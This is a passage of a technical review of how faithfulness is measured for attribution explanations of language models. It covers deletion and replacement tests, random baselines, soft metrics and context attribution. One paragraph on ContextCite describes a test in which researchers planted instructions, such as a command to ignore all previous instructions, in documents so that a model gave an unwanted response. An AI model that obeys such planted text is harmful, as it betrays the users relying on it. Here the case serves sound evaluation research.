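The remedy is to remove several words together, as comprehensiveness and LIME do. In a variant of their experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the top fifth of the words at once. The class flipped for 17 to 40% of sentences, compared with 7 to 18% when they removed only the top word. The variant used slightly different prompts, so not all of the increase comes from removing more words.

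Training can increase a model's use of repeated evidence. Fayyaz and colleagues tested models that were already good at identifying a person's medical profession from a short biography. Masking the words that gradients ranked highest changed 30% of Mistral's answers before it was fine-tuned on this task and 16% afterward. Masking every word still changed 85% after fine-tuning, so the model was not just giving a default answer. Fayyaz and colleagues think it had learned to use more clues, so the remaining words could make up for the masked ones.

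### Are the metrics at fault?

Huang and colleagues attribute the small changes in score to the metrics rather than the model. They argue that a human reader could not quantify the effect of one missing word, and that the same is true of ChatGPT, which they think reasons more like a person than earlier models do.

This argument applies to self-explanations, where the model has to write a score for each word, but not to occlusion or comprehensiveness. A researcher computes those by running the model on the original text and on the text with words removed, so neither a person nor the model has to estimate the effect of a missing word. The weak point in the experiment was the written confidence number.

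Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removal tests don't suit language models, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, deleting a comma can change a prediction, and a model may ignore the input and answer from what it already knows. The first two problems would make scores noisy rather than flat. On the third, they concede that a flat score can be evidence against an explanation. If the prediction stays the same without the words an explanation names, the model may not have relied on them.

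In such cases, the test may have exposed a fault in the model. When Ismailov and Asanova reversed a key word in a programming problem, for example by changing "max" to "min", only 54% of the generated programs changed accordingly. A faithful explanation of the other programs would not name the reversed word, so an explanation that did should score low.

Removal tests can sometimes distinguish between explanation methods on language models too. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed in two shops. Across ten datasets, explanations from methods that repeatedly alter the input were significantly more reliable than the models' self-explanations. One reason may be that a single detail, such as a model number, often determines whether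 two records match, so the evidence is repeated less than in a film review.

Self-explanations and LIME scored about equally well on ChatGPT, so Huang and colleagues suggested that self-explanations could replace LIME and take less computation. They also concluded that their metrics may not have been sensitive enough to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. If so, the similar scores are not evidence that the self-explanations were as faithful as LIME's.

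## Does the verdict on a language model depend on how words are removed?

Huang and colleagues' experiment on ChatGPT lacked a random baseline. ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation), a framework released in March 2026, includes one in every test. It also runs each test with two removal operators to check whether the result depends on the operator. On one language model, the same type of explanation beat 86.4% of random word sets under one operator and only 42.6% under the other.

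### Fifty random sets of words

ICE's basic measure is a normalised retention score. The tester keeps the words an explanation ranks highest, removes the rest and measures how much of the model's signal for its original answer remains. A score of 1 means the kept words preserve all of that signal. The measure resembles sufficiency, except that a higher score is better.

The tester then draws 50 random sets of words from the same text, each as large as the explanation's set, and scores them with the same operator. The explanation's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats. An explanation that picks words at random should have a win rate of about 50%. The ICE researchers call explanations faithful above 60%, weakly faithful from 55 to 60% and near-random from 50 to 55%. Below 50%, they call them "anti-faithful", because random words did better.

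If an operator makes texts so odd that the model loses confidence whatever words remain, the model loses confidence on the random sets too, and the win rate stays near 50%. ICE therefore corrects for some of the effect of unfamiliar inputs without altering the model, whereas F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy. But scoring 50 random sets for every explanation takes about 50 times as much computation as a single score.

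Samek and colleagues used a random baseline in 2015, long before ICE. Sun also uses one. Some explanations name whole phrases and so cover more words than a list of single words, so Sun adjusts the number of items taken from each explanation to make every method remove the same number of tokens. Sun then removes that many random tokens for comparison. ICE adds a separate set of random comparisons for each text, which allows a significance test.

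That test is hard to pass. The ICE paper first applied it to BERT, with four attribution methods on five datasets. In 17 of the 20 combinations, no explanation was significantly better than random words. The exceptions were LIME on SST-2, with 11.4% of explanations significant, and gradients and attention on IMDB, with 57.4% and 33.2%. This is weak evidence that the other explanations were unfaithful, because short texts offer few distinct sets of words to compare. If the test keeps two words of a ten-word sentence, there are only 45 possible pairs, and many share a word with the explanation.

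### Two operators, two verdicts

ICE's first operator deletes the unwanted words. The second, called retrieval infill, replaces them with words from other texts, so that the model isn't given a bare fragment. For the film-review phrase "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the same explanation of the same model retained 0.79 of the signal under one operator and 0.39 under the other.

The two runs test different things. If an explanation names only "gorgeous", deleting the other words leaves a one-word review, which tests whether that word is enough on its own to produce the model's answer. Replacing the other words leaves "gorgeous" among unrelated words, perhaps including "tedious", which tests whether "gorgeous" still decides the answer when other words can also influence it.

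The researchers tested seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, using attention weights and gradients as explanations. The datasets were SST-2 (single film-review sentences), IMDB (full film reviews), e-SNLI (sentence pairs) and AG-News (news topics). The table gives the win rates of the attention explanations in percent, first with deletion and then with replacement:

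| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 60.6 → 52.4 | 44.0 → 38.3 | 64.0 → 68.2 | 70.8 → 73.2 |
| LFM2 (2.6 billion) | 45.4 → 45.5 | 50.3 → 49.4 | 66.6 → 65.5 | 57.0 → 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 53.2 → 52.7 | 71.3 → 91.8 | 86.4 → 42.6 | 56.0 → 56.9 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 57.5 → 56.1 | 83.8 → 89.8 | 71.1 → 67.5 | 51.7 → 42.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 68.4 → 59.6 | 94.9 → 96.3 | 77.3 → 77.5 | 62.2 → 59.8 |
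| DeepSeek (7 billion) | 62.2 → 53.9 | 84.6 → 80.5 | 63.7 → 65.5 | 49.4 → 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 53.2 → 51.5 | 52.5 → 75.3 | 85.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 49.4 |

The largest change is for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Its attention explanations had the highest win rate of the seven models when words were deleted and the lowest when they were replaced. Sampling error can't explain this, since the 95% interval around the deletion result runs from 82.1 to 90.7%.

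The researchers report that 5 of the 28 comparisons cross the threshold for positive evidence, which matches a threshold of 55%. The count would be three at 50% and six at 60%. Most of the changes are small, with a median of about 3 percentage points and 24 of the 28 below 10. The other four all involve the two Llama models. On this evidence, changing the operator usually makes little difference but occasionally reverses the verdict, and a tester who uses only one operator can't tell which case applies.

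The pattern was similar in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. Both operators gave usable results in 39 combinations of model and language, and in 9 of these, switching operators moved the win rate across the 55% line. For Llama 3.1 in Arabic, the win rate fell from 63.4% with one operator to 44.8% with the other. DeepSeek's tokeniser failed on Hindi and Chinese when the tester replaced words, so an operator that works on one model may not run on another.

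### Why long reviews can reverse the pattern

Deletion usually gave a higher win rate than replacement on the shorter texts, and did so for six of the seven models on SST-2. On the long IMDB reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, and the average win rate was 74.5% with replacement and 68.8% with deletion.

Repetition is a likely reason. In a ten-word sentence, two random words often express no opinion, so an explanation that picks out an opinion word beats most random pairs when the other eight words are deleted. Replacing those eight with words from elsewhere adds noise, because some of the new words may express opinions of their own, and this pulls the win rate towards 50%.

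In a 200-word review, 40 words chosen at random probably include some praise or blame. If the other 160 words are deleted, those 40 may be enough to preserve the prediction, so a good explanation can do little better than a random choice. If the tester instead replaces the 160 with words from other reviews, the replacements can more easily outweigh a random set, which gives an advantage to an explanation that concentrates on opinion words.

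Text length can't fully explain the average rise, because all of it comes from the two Llama models, which gained 20.5 and 22.8 points. The other five models averaged 71.5% with deletion and 70.9% with replacement. Text length seems to matter, but so does something about how the Llama models handle fragments.

### Masks that the model never learned

Testers of BERT usually replace words with its mask token, so the researchers tried something similar on GPT-2. They used 100 SST-2 sentences and two placeholders, the token for unknown words and the token for padding:

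| Operator | Attention, win rate | Gradients, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| Padding token | 13.4% | 21.6% |

They attribute the low win rates to degenerate output. BERT was pre-trained on text containing mask tokens, but GPT-2 was not. Padding tokens fill out short texts so that a computer can process several together, and *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) notes that developers normally hide them from the model in training. In the standard GPT-2 software, the end-of-text token is also the unknown-word token, and people commonly use it for padding. This would explain why the two masked results are almost identical, and it would mean that GPT-2 processed each masked sentence as a series of short, unfinished documents.

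Degenerate output alone should produce a win rate near 50%, since it would affect explanations and random sets alike. A rate of 13% may come from ties. If the model's output is the same whichever words remain, the explanation ties with all 50 random sets, and a strict count records each tie as a loss. In that case, the low rate reflects a test that cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones, rather than an explanation that picks the wrong words.

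*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that a mask token removes a word's meaning from a language model's input without introducing out-of-distribution artefacts. The GPT-2 result is evidence against this as a general rule, although a model that has learned a suitable mask token may behave better.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) also reports more reassuring results on newer models. It introduces gradient-based attribution methods and compares them with older ones by blanking out tokens on two tasks, translation and predicting the last word of a passage. The main test replaced each token's internal vector with zeros. Using padding tokens instead left the new methods' ranking against the older ones unchanged on Llama and Qwen models. This is compatible with the ICE results, because two operators can rank two explanations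 the same way and still give different results on whether either beats random words.

A tester can also hide a word without putting anything in its place. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this by changing the attention mask, which controls the tokens a model can use, so that no later step can use the hidden token. The other tokens keep their positions, whereas deletion shifts them and may change how the remaining text splits into tokens. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) prefers this method for a model that handles both images and text, because substitutes such as black pixels still carry information. However, a model may never have seen text with gaps like these in training either.

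### Explanations worse than random

With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%. Four of these used attention and 14 used gradients, which is half of the 28 gradient combinations. Gradient win rates varied by dataset. On Llama 3.1, they were 97.2% on e-SNLI but 46.0% on SST-2 and 42.2% on AG-News.

In one of the worst cases, a sentence containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", gradients on Llama 3.1 ranked the word "a" highest and ignored all three adjectives. The explanation beat none of the random sets. In similar sentences, the top-ranked word was again "a" or another function word near the beginning. Raw retention would have given this explanation a low score, but it would not have shown whether the explanation was poor or the model handled fragments badly. The random sets rule out the second possibility, because other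 fragments of the same size did better.

The count of 18 is limited evidence, though, because about 28 of the 56 explanations would have fallen below 50% if all had been no better than chance. Some of the 18 are also very close to 50%, such as DeepSeek on AG-News at 49.4%. Results far below 50%, such as 29.5% for gradients on GPT-2 with e-SNLI, are stronger evidence.

Ties may also lower the win rates. In a very short sentence, some of the 50 random sets are likely to match the explanation's set exactly, and a win rate of 0% suggests that ICE counts these matches as losses. The true chance level would then be a little below 50%.

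Huang and Chan ran deletion and insertion tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, comparing eight attribution methods with random word scores. Of the 48 combinations of model, dataset and method, 10 did worse than random on deletion, but only one did on insertion.

An explanation that is "worse than random" on one test may be quite informative on another. Huang and Chan tested plain gradients on Llama with IMDB reviews. Their deletion score, where higher is better, was 0.168 for gradients and 0.177 for random scores. Their insertion score, where lower is better, was 0.136 for gradients and 0.172 for random scores. The top-ranked words therefore helped restore the prediction, but removing them did no more damage than removing random words. Repeated evidence in long reviews would produce this result. The deletion gap is also small enough to be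 noise.

The problem also occurs in larger models. Huang and Chan tested seven attribution methods on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using a measure similar to comprehensiveness that hides words with a probability that depends on their importance scores. On average, three of the methods did slightly worse than random importance scores.

### When removing anything hurts

A raw score can also be high when the explanation is poor. ICE compared win rates with raw comprehensiveness on 120 configurations from ten larger models, this time removing parts of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A configuration could have a raw score of 0.86 and a win rate of only 20%.

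Removing random parts of the same size usually did even more harm than removing the parts the explanation had picked, so the comprehensiveness score of 0.86 was no evidence that the explanation had found the parts that mattered most. The score would normally be considered very good, since the maximum is 1, but here it was high because the model depended on its reasoning being intact.

Models differ greatly in how much their answers depend on their written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed less than 18% of the time for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, and 74 to 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. Raw comprehensiveness would therefore tend to be high for o4-mini and low for GPT-5.4, even if their explanations were equally good.

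The size of the removed pieces matters too. On 50 school math problems, ICE measured how much DeepSeek-R1-7B's answer depended on the parts removed. Removing single tokens gave a score of 0.13, and removing whole steps gave 0.80. A model can often guess a missing word in a line of arithmetic from the words around it, but a missing step is harder to recover.

### Replacements that carry an answer

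ICE's replacement words come from texts in the same dataset, so they look natural but may carry evidence about the label. Suppose a tester keeps "dull" from a negative review and fills the gaps with words from other reviews. If the new words include "superb", the prediction may flip even though the explanation was right. If they include "tedious", a poor explanation may seem to preserve the prediction. The ICE paper acknowledges that the replacement words can make explanations look less faithful than they are.

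On e-SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, inserting unrelated words can also change the question. If either sentence is filled with them, the two may no longer have anything to do with each other. This may have contributed to the fall in Llama 3.2's win rate from 86.4% to 42.6%, though it doesn't explain why Qwen's rate stayed at 77%.

Meaningless placeholders can also favour an answer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied missingness bias, a systematic shift towards certain classes when parts of an input are missing. They measured it by comparing how often a model chooses each class on intact and altered inputs. In their text experiments, they gave Llama 3.1 medical exam questions with the missing words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". If such a string pushes the model towards answer A, explanations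 of A will look sufficient whatever words they name, and good explanations of B will look poor.

In tests on images, text and tables, Sridhar and colleagues found that changing the replacement did not reliably help. For text, the change was to delete the words instead of replacing them. They instead fit a small linear correction to the model's output scores, so that its answers on altered inputs match its answers on intact ones. The correction has 20 adjustable numbers for a question with four options, and it reduced the bias without lowering accuracy.

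The correction takes little compute, but it requires the model's output scores, which some companies don't provide. The evidence that it improves explanations comes from experiments on brain scans, not on Llama. The correction also trains the corrected model to repeat its original answer even when the evidence is missing, which could shrink the drops that a deletion test measures.

### How stable the win rates are

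The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the operator. Across five prompts for SST-2, the win rate of attention on GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. This 29-point range is larger than all but one of the operator gaps in the table above. The prompt labelled "standard" gave 72.7% in this experiment but 60.6% in the main results.

GPT-2 was also bad at some of the tasks. With the standard prompt, it classified 52% of the SST-2 sentences correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. On e-SNLI, its accuracy was between 31 and 34%, when guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. One of the e-SNLI prompts gave attention a win rate of 95.5% at an accuracy of 31%. An explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful, and is often useful. But GPT-2 was apparently not judging whether one sentence follows from another, so this result concerns whatever else it was doing with that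 prompt.

Changing how many words are kept can reverse which explanation method scores higher. For German texts on GPT-2, gradients scored 54.5% and attention 47.2% when the researchers kept a tenth of the words. When they kept half, attention scored 66.6% and gradients 42.0%.

One of the study's most extreme results is hard to reconcile with another of its experiments. In the main experiment, attention on GPT-2 had a win rate of 15.8% in French (95% interval 11.2% to 20.4%). In the experiment that varied the number of kept words, attention's win rate in French was never below 47.6%. The interval accounts for variation between texts, but not for whatever else differed between the two experiments.

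This instability also weakens the finding that an explanation's faithfulness had almost no correlation with its plausibility, measured by how well it matched human-marked evidence. The correlations on three models were all below 0.04, but noise in the win rates would push them towards zero even if faithfulness and plausibility were related, different as they are, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

Beating random words is an easy test. Most words in a sentence are function words, so a method that picked nouns and adjectives without using the model would often beat random selection. Deletion may also favour explanations made up of neighbouring words, because these leave a more natural fragment than words scattered at random. A harder test would compare each explanation with random sets that have the same mix of word types and the same spacing.

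### What agreement between operators can establish

The ICE paper recommends comparing results across operators instead of relying on a single score. It treats agreement between operators, such as the 77.3% and 77.5% for Qwen on e-SNLI, as a sign of genuine faithfulness. Agreement does make it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of one operator, because the two operators damage the text in fairly different ways. Deletion makes it short and broken, while replacement keeps it long but makes it incoherent.

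Two operators can still share a fault. Both of ICE's operators leave the model with text that no person would write, and both test whether the kept words are enough, not whether the model needs them. In Huang and Chan's results, switching from insertion to deletion made some explanations look worse than random.

Disagreement doesn't prove unfaithfulness either. Picard and colleagues used a model that computes 2a + b to show that two operators can rank the inputs in opposite orders and both be correct. Because results depend on the operator, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing attribution methods only under identical perturbations. That makes a comparison fair, but the result still applies only to the chosen operator.

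*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions (here, a way of deleting or replacing words) and a tolerance. A faithful attribution must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. Under this definition, win rates of 86.4% and 42.6% for the same type of explanation don't conflict, because they belong to different families of interventions. But neither would be a valid measure of faithfulness for Llama 3.2 unless its training had included texts with most of their words deleted or replaced.

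## How are the tests adapted to models that generate text?

Most of the experiments so far reduced a language model's output to one word, such as "Positive". A model that writes whole sentences computes a new probability distribution for every token, so there is no single probability to track. Each token also depends on the tokens before it, so deleting part of the prompt can change an answer directly or by changing something the model wrote earlier. A deletion may also change the wording of an answer without changing its meaning, for example from "The bridge closed in 1998" to "It shut in 1998".

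### Turning an answer into a number

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared several ways to reduce an answer to a number. If the tester can see the model's probabilities, the usual choice is the average log-probability of the original answer. For an input x and an answer with the tokens r₁ to r_T:

score(x) = (1/T) × Σ log p(r_t | x, r₁, …, r_{t−1}), summed over *t* = 1, …, T

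The tester feeds the model its original answer token by token, rather than having it write a new one, and records the probability it gives to each next token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* computes its attributions in the same way. For a one-token answer, the score is the log-probability of a class.

The size of the score depends on whether the tester averages or adds up the tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose a name takes four tokens, and deleting the evidence lowers the probability of the first from 0.9 to 0.1. The other three probabilities hardly change, because the first token makes the rest easy to predict. The log-probability then drops by 2.20 in total, or 0.55 per token on average. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the average and *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the total, so their figures are not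 comparable.

Feeding the original answer back in can also hide an effect. Suppose a prompt states that Ana has 12 apples and gives away 5, and the model writes "12 − 5 = 7, so the answer is 7". The last "7" stays likely even if the tester deletes the 12 from the prompt, because the calculation is already written out. The deletion changes only the probabilities of earlier tokens, so a tester who scores just the last one would conclude that the prompt hardly mattered.

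*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes attributions for such multi-step answers. It evaluates them by blanking out the prompt's sentences in order of importance and tracking the probability of the output. The graphs improved all five attribution methods they were built on, in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions. This is weaker evidence than 40 independent wins, because both metrics rely on the same kind of sentence removal.

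When a company provides only text, the tester has to have the model answer again and compare the new answer with the old one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several similarity measures, including BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their internal vectors in a BERT model, and a measure that uses a separate model to check whether one answer follows from the other. Rewording has little effect on these measures, but they can't detect a change in probability that leaves the text the same. They may also miss small changes that matter, such as from "closed in 1989" to "closed in 1998".

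Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of the text-only measures produced explanations similar to those based on log-probabilities, depending on the model and the task. In a user study, people perceived some methods as more faithful than others that had similar results in the automated tests. These impressions are evidence that an explanation is plausible to people, but not that it is faithful to the model.

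### Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency

Ordinary comprehensiveness removes all the top-ranked words completely, regardless of their relative importance. Two methods that rank "like" and "movie" as the top two words get the same score, even if they rank them in opposite order. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed a softer form of removal that uses every word's importance score. They hoped this would also produce fewer out-of-distribution inputs.

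A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. To test sufficiency, Zhao and Aletras keep each number in a token's vector with a probability equal to the token's importance score and set the others to zero. A token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its numbers. To test comprehensiveness, they keep each number with a probability of 1 minus the score, so the most important tokens lose the most numbers.

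They then compare the damage with the effect of an input made entirely of zeros. Let D be the drop in the probability of the predicted class, counted as zero if the probability rises. Their formulas simplify to:

soft sufficiency = (D_zero − D_keep) / D_zero

soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D_zero

Here D_keep is the drop in probability when important tokens are mostly kept, D_remove is the drop when they are mostly removed, and D_zero is the drop for the all-zero input. Higher scores are better for both soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, unlike ordinary sufficiency, where lower is better. For "The plot is dull", suppose the all-zero input lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50, so D_zero is 0.45. If D_keep is 0.09 and D_remove is 0.27, soft sufficiency is 0.80 and soft comprehensiveness is 0.60.

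Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted these measures to text generation. They first tried treating the next token as the class, but damaging the input often reduced that token's probability almost to zero. The drop was then about as large as the original probability, which makes it hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

They therefore compared the whole distribution over the vocabulary before and after the damage, using the Hellinger distance:

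H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ), summed over every token *i* in the vocabulary

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens. It replaces the drop D in both formulas, and a negative soft sufficiency counts as zero.

The Hellinger distance also counts changes in the probabilities of words the model didn't write. Suppose a model gives "Nashville" a probability of 0.6 and "Memphis" 0.4, and after the input is damaged it gives "Nashville" 0.6 and "Knoxville" 0.4. The distance is 0.63, although the probability of "Nashville" hasn't changed. An explanation of why the model wrote "Nashville" can therefore score well for naming input words that affected only the probabilities of the alternatives.

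For longer outputs, Zhao and Shan computed the measures at every fifth token and averaged the results. They tested six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Their own attribution method, ReAGent, repeatedly replaces random parts of the input with words predicted by RoBERTa and records how the probability of the next token changes. ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 averages across models and tasks.

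One of their tasks offers a partial check on the soft measures. Each prompt contains a cue, such as "Tennessee", and leads up to a related word, such as "Nashville". On the smallest GPT-2 model, 94% of the explanations from attention weights included the cue, compared with 93% for ReAGent. Yet on both soft measures, attention scored slightly lower than random importance scores, while ReAGent scored far higher. A good explanation involves more than including the cue, but such a large gap between two methods that included it about equally often suggests that the measures also depended on something else.

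### Scores that rise with the number of words kept

Huang and Chan found that an attribution method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the input in the sufficiency test and destroys more of it in the comprehensiveness test. This improves both results even if the method ranks the words no better than other methods do.

They showed this on IMDB reviews with a Llama model. The test kept 80 words on average when it used random importance scores, and 8 when it used scores from value zeroing, a form of occlusion that works inside the network. Random scores had the second-best soft sufficiency of the eight sets of scores, at 0.132, and value zeroing had the worst, at 0.032.

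Their correction raises every importance score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. All methods then keep the same expected share of the words. In this invented example, two methods score the words of the running example, and the target is 0.4:

| Word | Method A (α = 1) | Method B, original scores | Method B, corrected (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
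| plot | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| is | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| The | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Expected words kept | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Before the correction, method B keeps 50% more words than method A and is almost as likely to keep "dull". Afterwards, both keep 1.6 words on average, but A keeps "dull" 90% of the time and B only 64%. The correction preserves how the words rank by score but changes the scores themselves, so the test no longer evaluates the exact scores a method produced.

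Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, averaging 15 random samples at each, and report the area under the resulting curve. On the IMDB reviews, random scores fell to last place in sufficiency. The table gives averages over five datasets, two of which involve open-ended writing. Higher is better throughout:

| Importance scores from | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
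|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

Every method beats random scores on sufficiency, but none is clearly best. Apart from ReAGent, they score within 0.02 of each other on each model. ReAGent's low scores don't prove that its earlier success came from the flaw, because Huang and Chan tested different models and ran a version of it that needs less compute, with at most 32 replacement steps per run.

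Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention and has the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On Llama, it leads only because of BoolQ, where it scored 2.398, while no method scored above 0.82 on any of the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, its average would be 0.55, behind value zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. A score above 1 means that partly damaged inputs changed the model's output more than all-zero inputs did, which may reflect odd model behavior on damaged inputs rather than a good explanation.

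The comparison also favored Grad-ELLM because, for each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose the number of network layers it combines by checking which number scored best on these same measures. Its lead of 0.003 on Mistral is small enough that this choice alone could explain it.

The methods did better than random scores mainly when the target was above 0.5, so that more than half of the words were kept. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs the surrounding words to do the task or because the methods rank the top words badly.

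Zhao and Aletras blurred each word by deleting some of the numbers in its vector. Huang and Chan's version of the test also gives this up, and its formula keeps or deletes each word's vector as a whole. Every sample is then a text with complete gaps, as in an ordinary deletion test, and only the choice of gaps is random. Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may still differ from natural text.

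### Letting attention adapt or freezing it

Removing a word changes how a transformer processes the remaining words, because its attention weights depend on the input. The model may then rely more on other words. If a review calls a film both dull and tedious, zeroing "dull" may shift attention to "tedious" and keep the prediction stable.

Huang and Chan therefore ran their tests in two ways. In the main version, the model recomputes its attention weights for the input with words zeroed out. In the other, it reuses the weights from the intact input, so the output changes mainly because the zeroed words no longer contribute their content.

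This choice changed the comprehensiveness ranking on Llama. Among the eight methods and random scores, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh, and value zeroing rose from eighth to first. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM stayed first. But on SST-2, random scores reached 1.031 with frozen attention, higher than six of the eight methods.

Adaptive attention shows what the model would do without the words, including any use of substitutes. Frozen attention comes closer to measuring what the words contributed to the original answer, but it combines attention weights from one input with content from another, which never happens in normal use. It can also underrate a word that mattered because it directed attention elsewhere, since the stored weights still carry that influence after the word is removed. Freezing attention also requires access to the model's internals, which rules it out for most commercial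 models.

### Tracing a statement to its source

Chatbots often answer from documents that a user or search tool supplies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the term "context attribution" for finding which parts of the documents led to a statement. This differs from ordinary citation, which looks for text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement even though no passage supports it.

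Cohen-Wang and colleagues usually treat each sentence of the context as one source and delete it outright. Their main measure is a version of comprehensiveness for a response R:

top-k drop = log p(R | full context) − log p(R | context without the *k* highest-scoring sources)

To explain one statement within a longer response, they use the probability of that statement given everything the model wrote before it. As in the apple example, this method can miss a source that influenced the statement through the earlier text.

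The second measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests all the importance scores together. The tester deletes random sets of sentences and adds up the scores of those that remain. If the attribution is good, these sums should rank in the same order as the probabilities of the response. For example, if three sentences have scores of 5, 2 and 1, the response should be more probable when the first and third are kept than when the second and third are kept.

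The attribution method ContextCite also deletes random sets of sentences. It fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities, with a technique that sets most of the weights to zero. The remaining weights are the importance scores. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while occlusion would have needed 98. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat occlusion, attention, gradients and text similarity on both measures, across three datasets and two models. Attention came close on Llama 3 but did badly on the smaller Phi-3-mini.

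ContextCite has an advantage on the second measure because it learns from the same kind of random deletion that the measure uses. A test where the cause is already known is more independent of the method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran one by planting instructions in documents, such as a command to ignore all previous instructions, that made the model give an unwanted response. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This task is easier than finding the source of an ordinary factual statement, because planted instructions have an unusually strong effect.

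A model may answer from what it learned in training, as with the biomedical questions that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used. The top-k drop is then close to zero for every method, but the linear datamodeling score still ranks the tiny remaining differences, some of which may be noise. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) deals with this situation and describes the same two measures.

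Long documents take more computation to explain. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *TracLLM* that existing attribution methods, such as those based on Shapley values (the idea behind SHAP), are slow or inaccurate on long contexts, and they use a guided search to speed them up. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score whole sentences first, then split only the most interesting ones into phrases or words. They also limit the number of model runs to a fixed multiple of the number of parts, such as ten runs per part, whereas standard LIME uses thousands of runs.

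### Passages that contradict the model's memory

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, built test cases in which they knew where the model's answer came from. They first asked the model a question without context, then supplied a passage with a different answer. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model then answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it must have used its memory.

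They also ran the standard removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with log-probabilities in place of probabilities. They averaged the results over the top 1 to 5 tokens for short inputs and the top 1 to 5% of tokens for long ones. A difference in log-probability reflects proportional change, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 counts the same as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. This keeps changes in small probabilities visible, but a large proportional change in a very unlikely answer can dominate an average.

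Integrated gradients and attention did well on the removal tests but were almost useless for telling whether a model had used the passage or its memory. Sun and colleagues measured how much knowing the five highest importance scores in the passage reduces uncertainty about which source the model used. Occlusion scores typically reduced it by about 20%, and integrated gradients and attention scores by about 9%.

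Yet when the model had copied the answer word from the passage, integrated gradients ranked that word higher than occlusion did. A method that highlights the answer word whether or not the model used it could also rank the word high, but it would fail to separate the two cases.

Sun and colleagues also examined cases where the model copied an answer from the passage but the explanation didn't rank that answer among the top five tokens. In about half of these cases on two of the four datasets, the explanation concentrated instead on words in the question, such as "What". Deleting part of the question may well lower the probability of the answer, so a removal test can give such an explanation a good score even though it doesn't show where the answer came from.

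The best method overall was MechLight, which Sun and colleagues designed. It finds which of the network's many attention heads contributes most to the model's choice of one answer over its rival, and displays that head's attention weights. It works only when both candidate answers are known in advance, which is rarely the case outside a controlled test.

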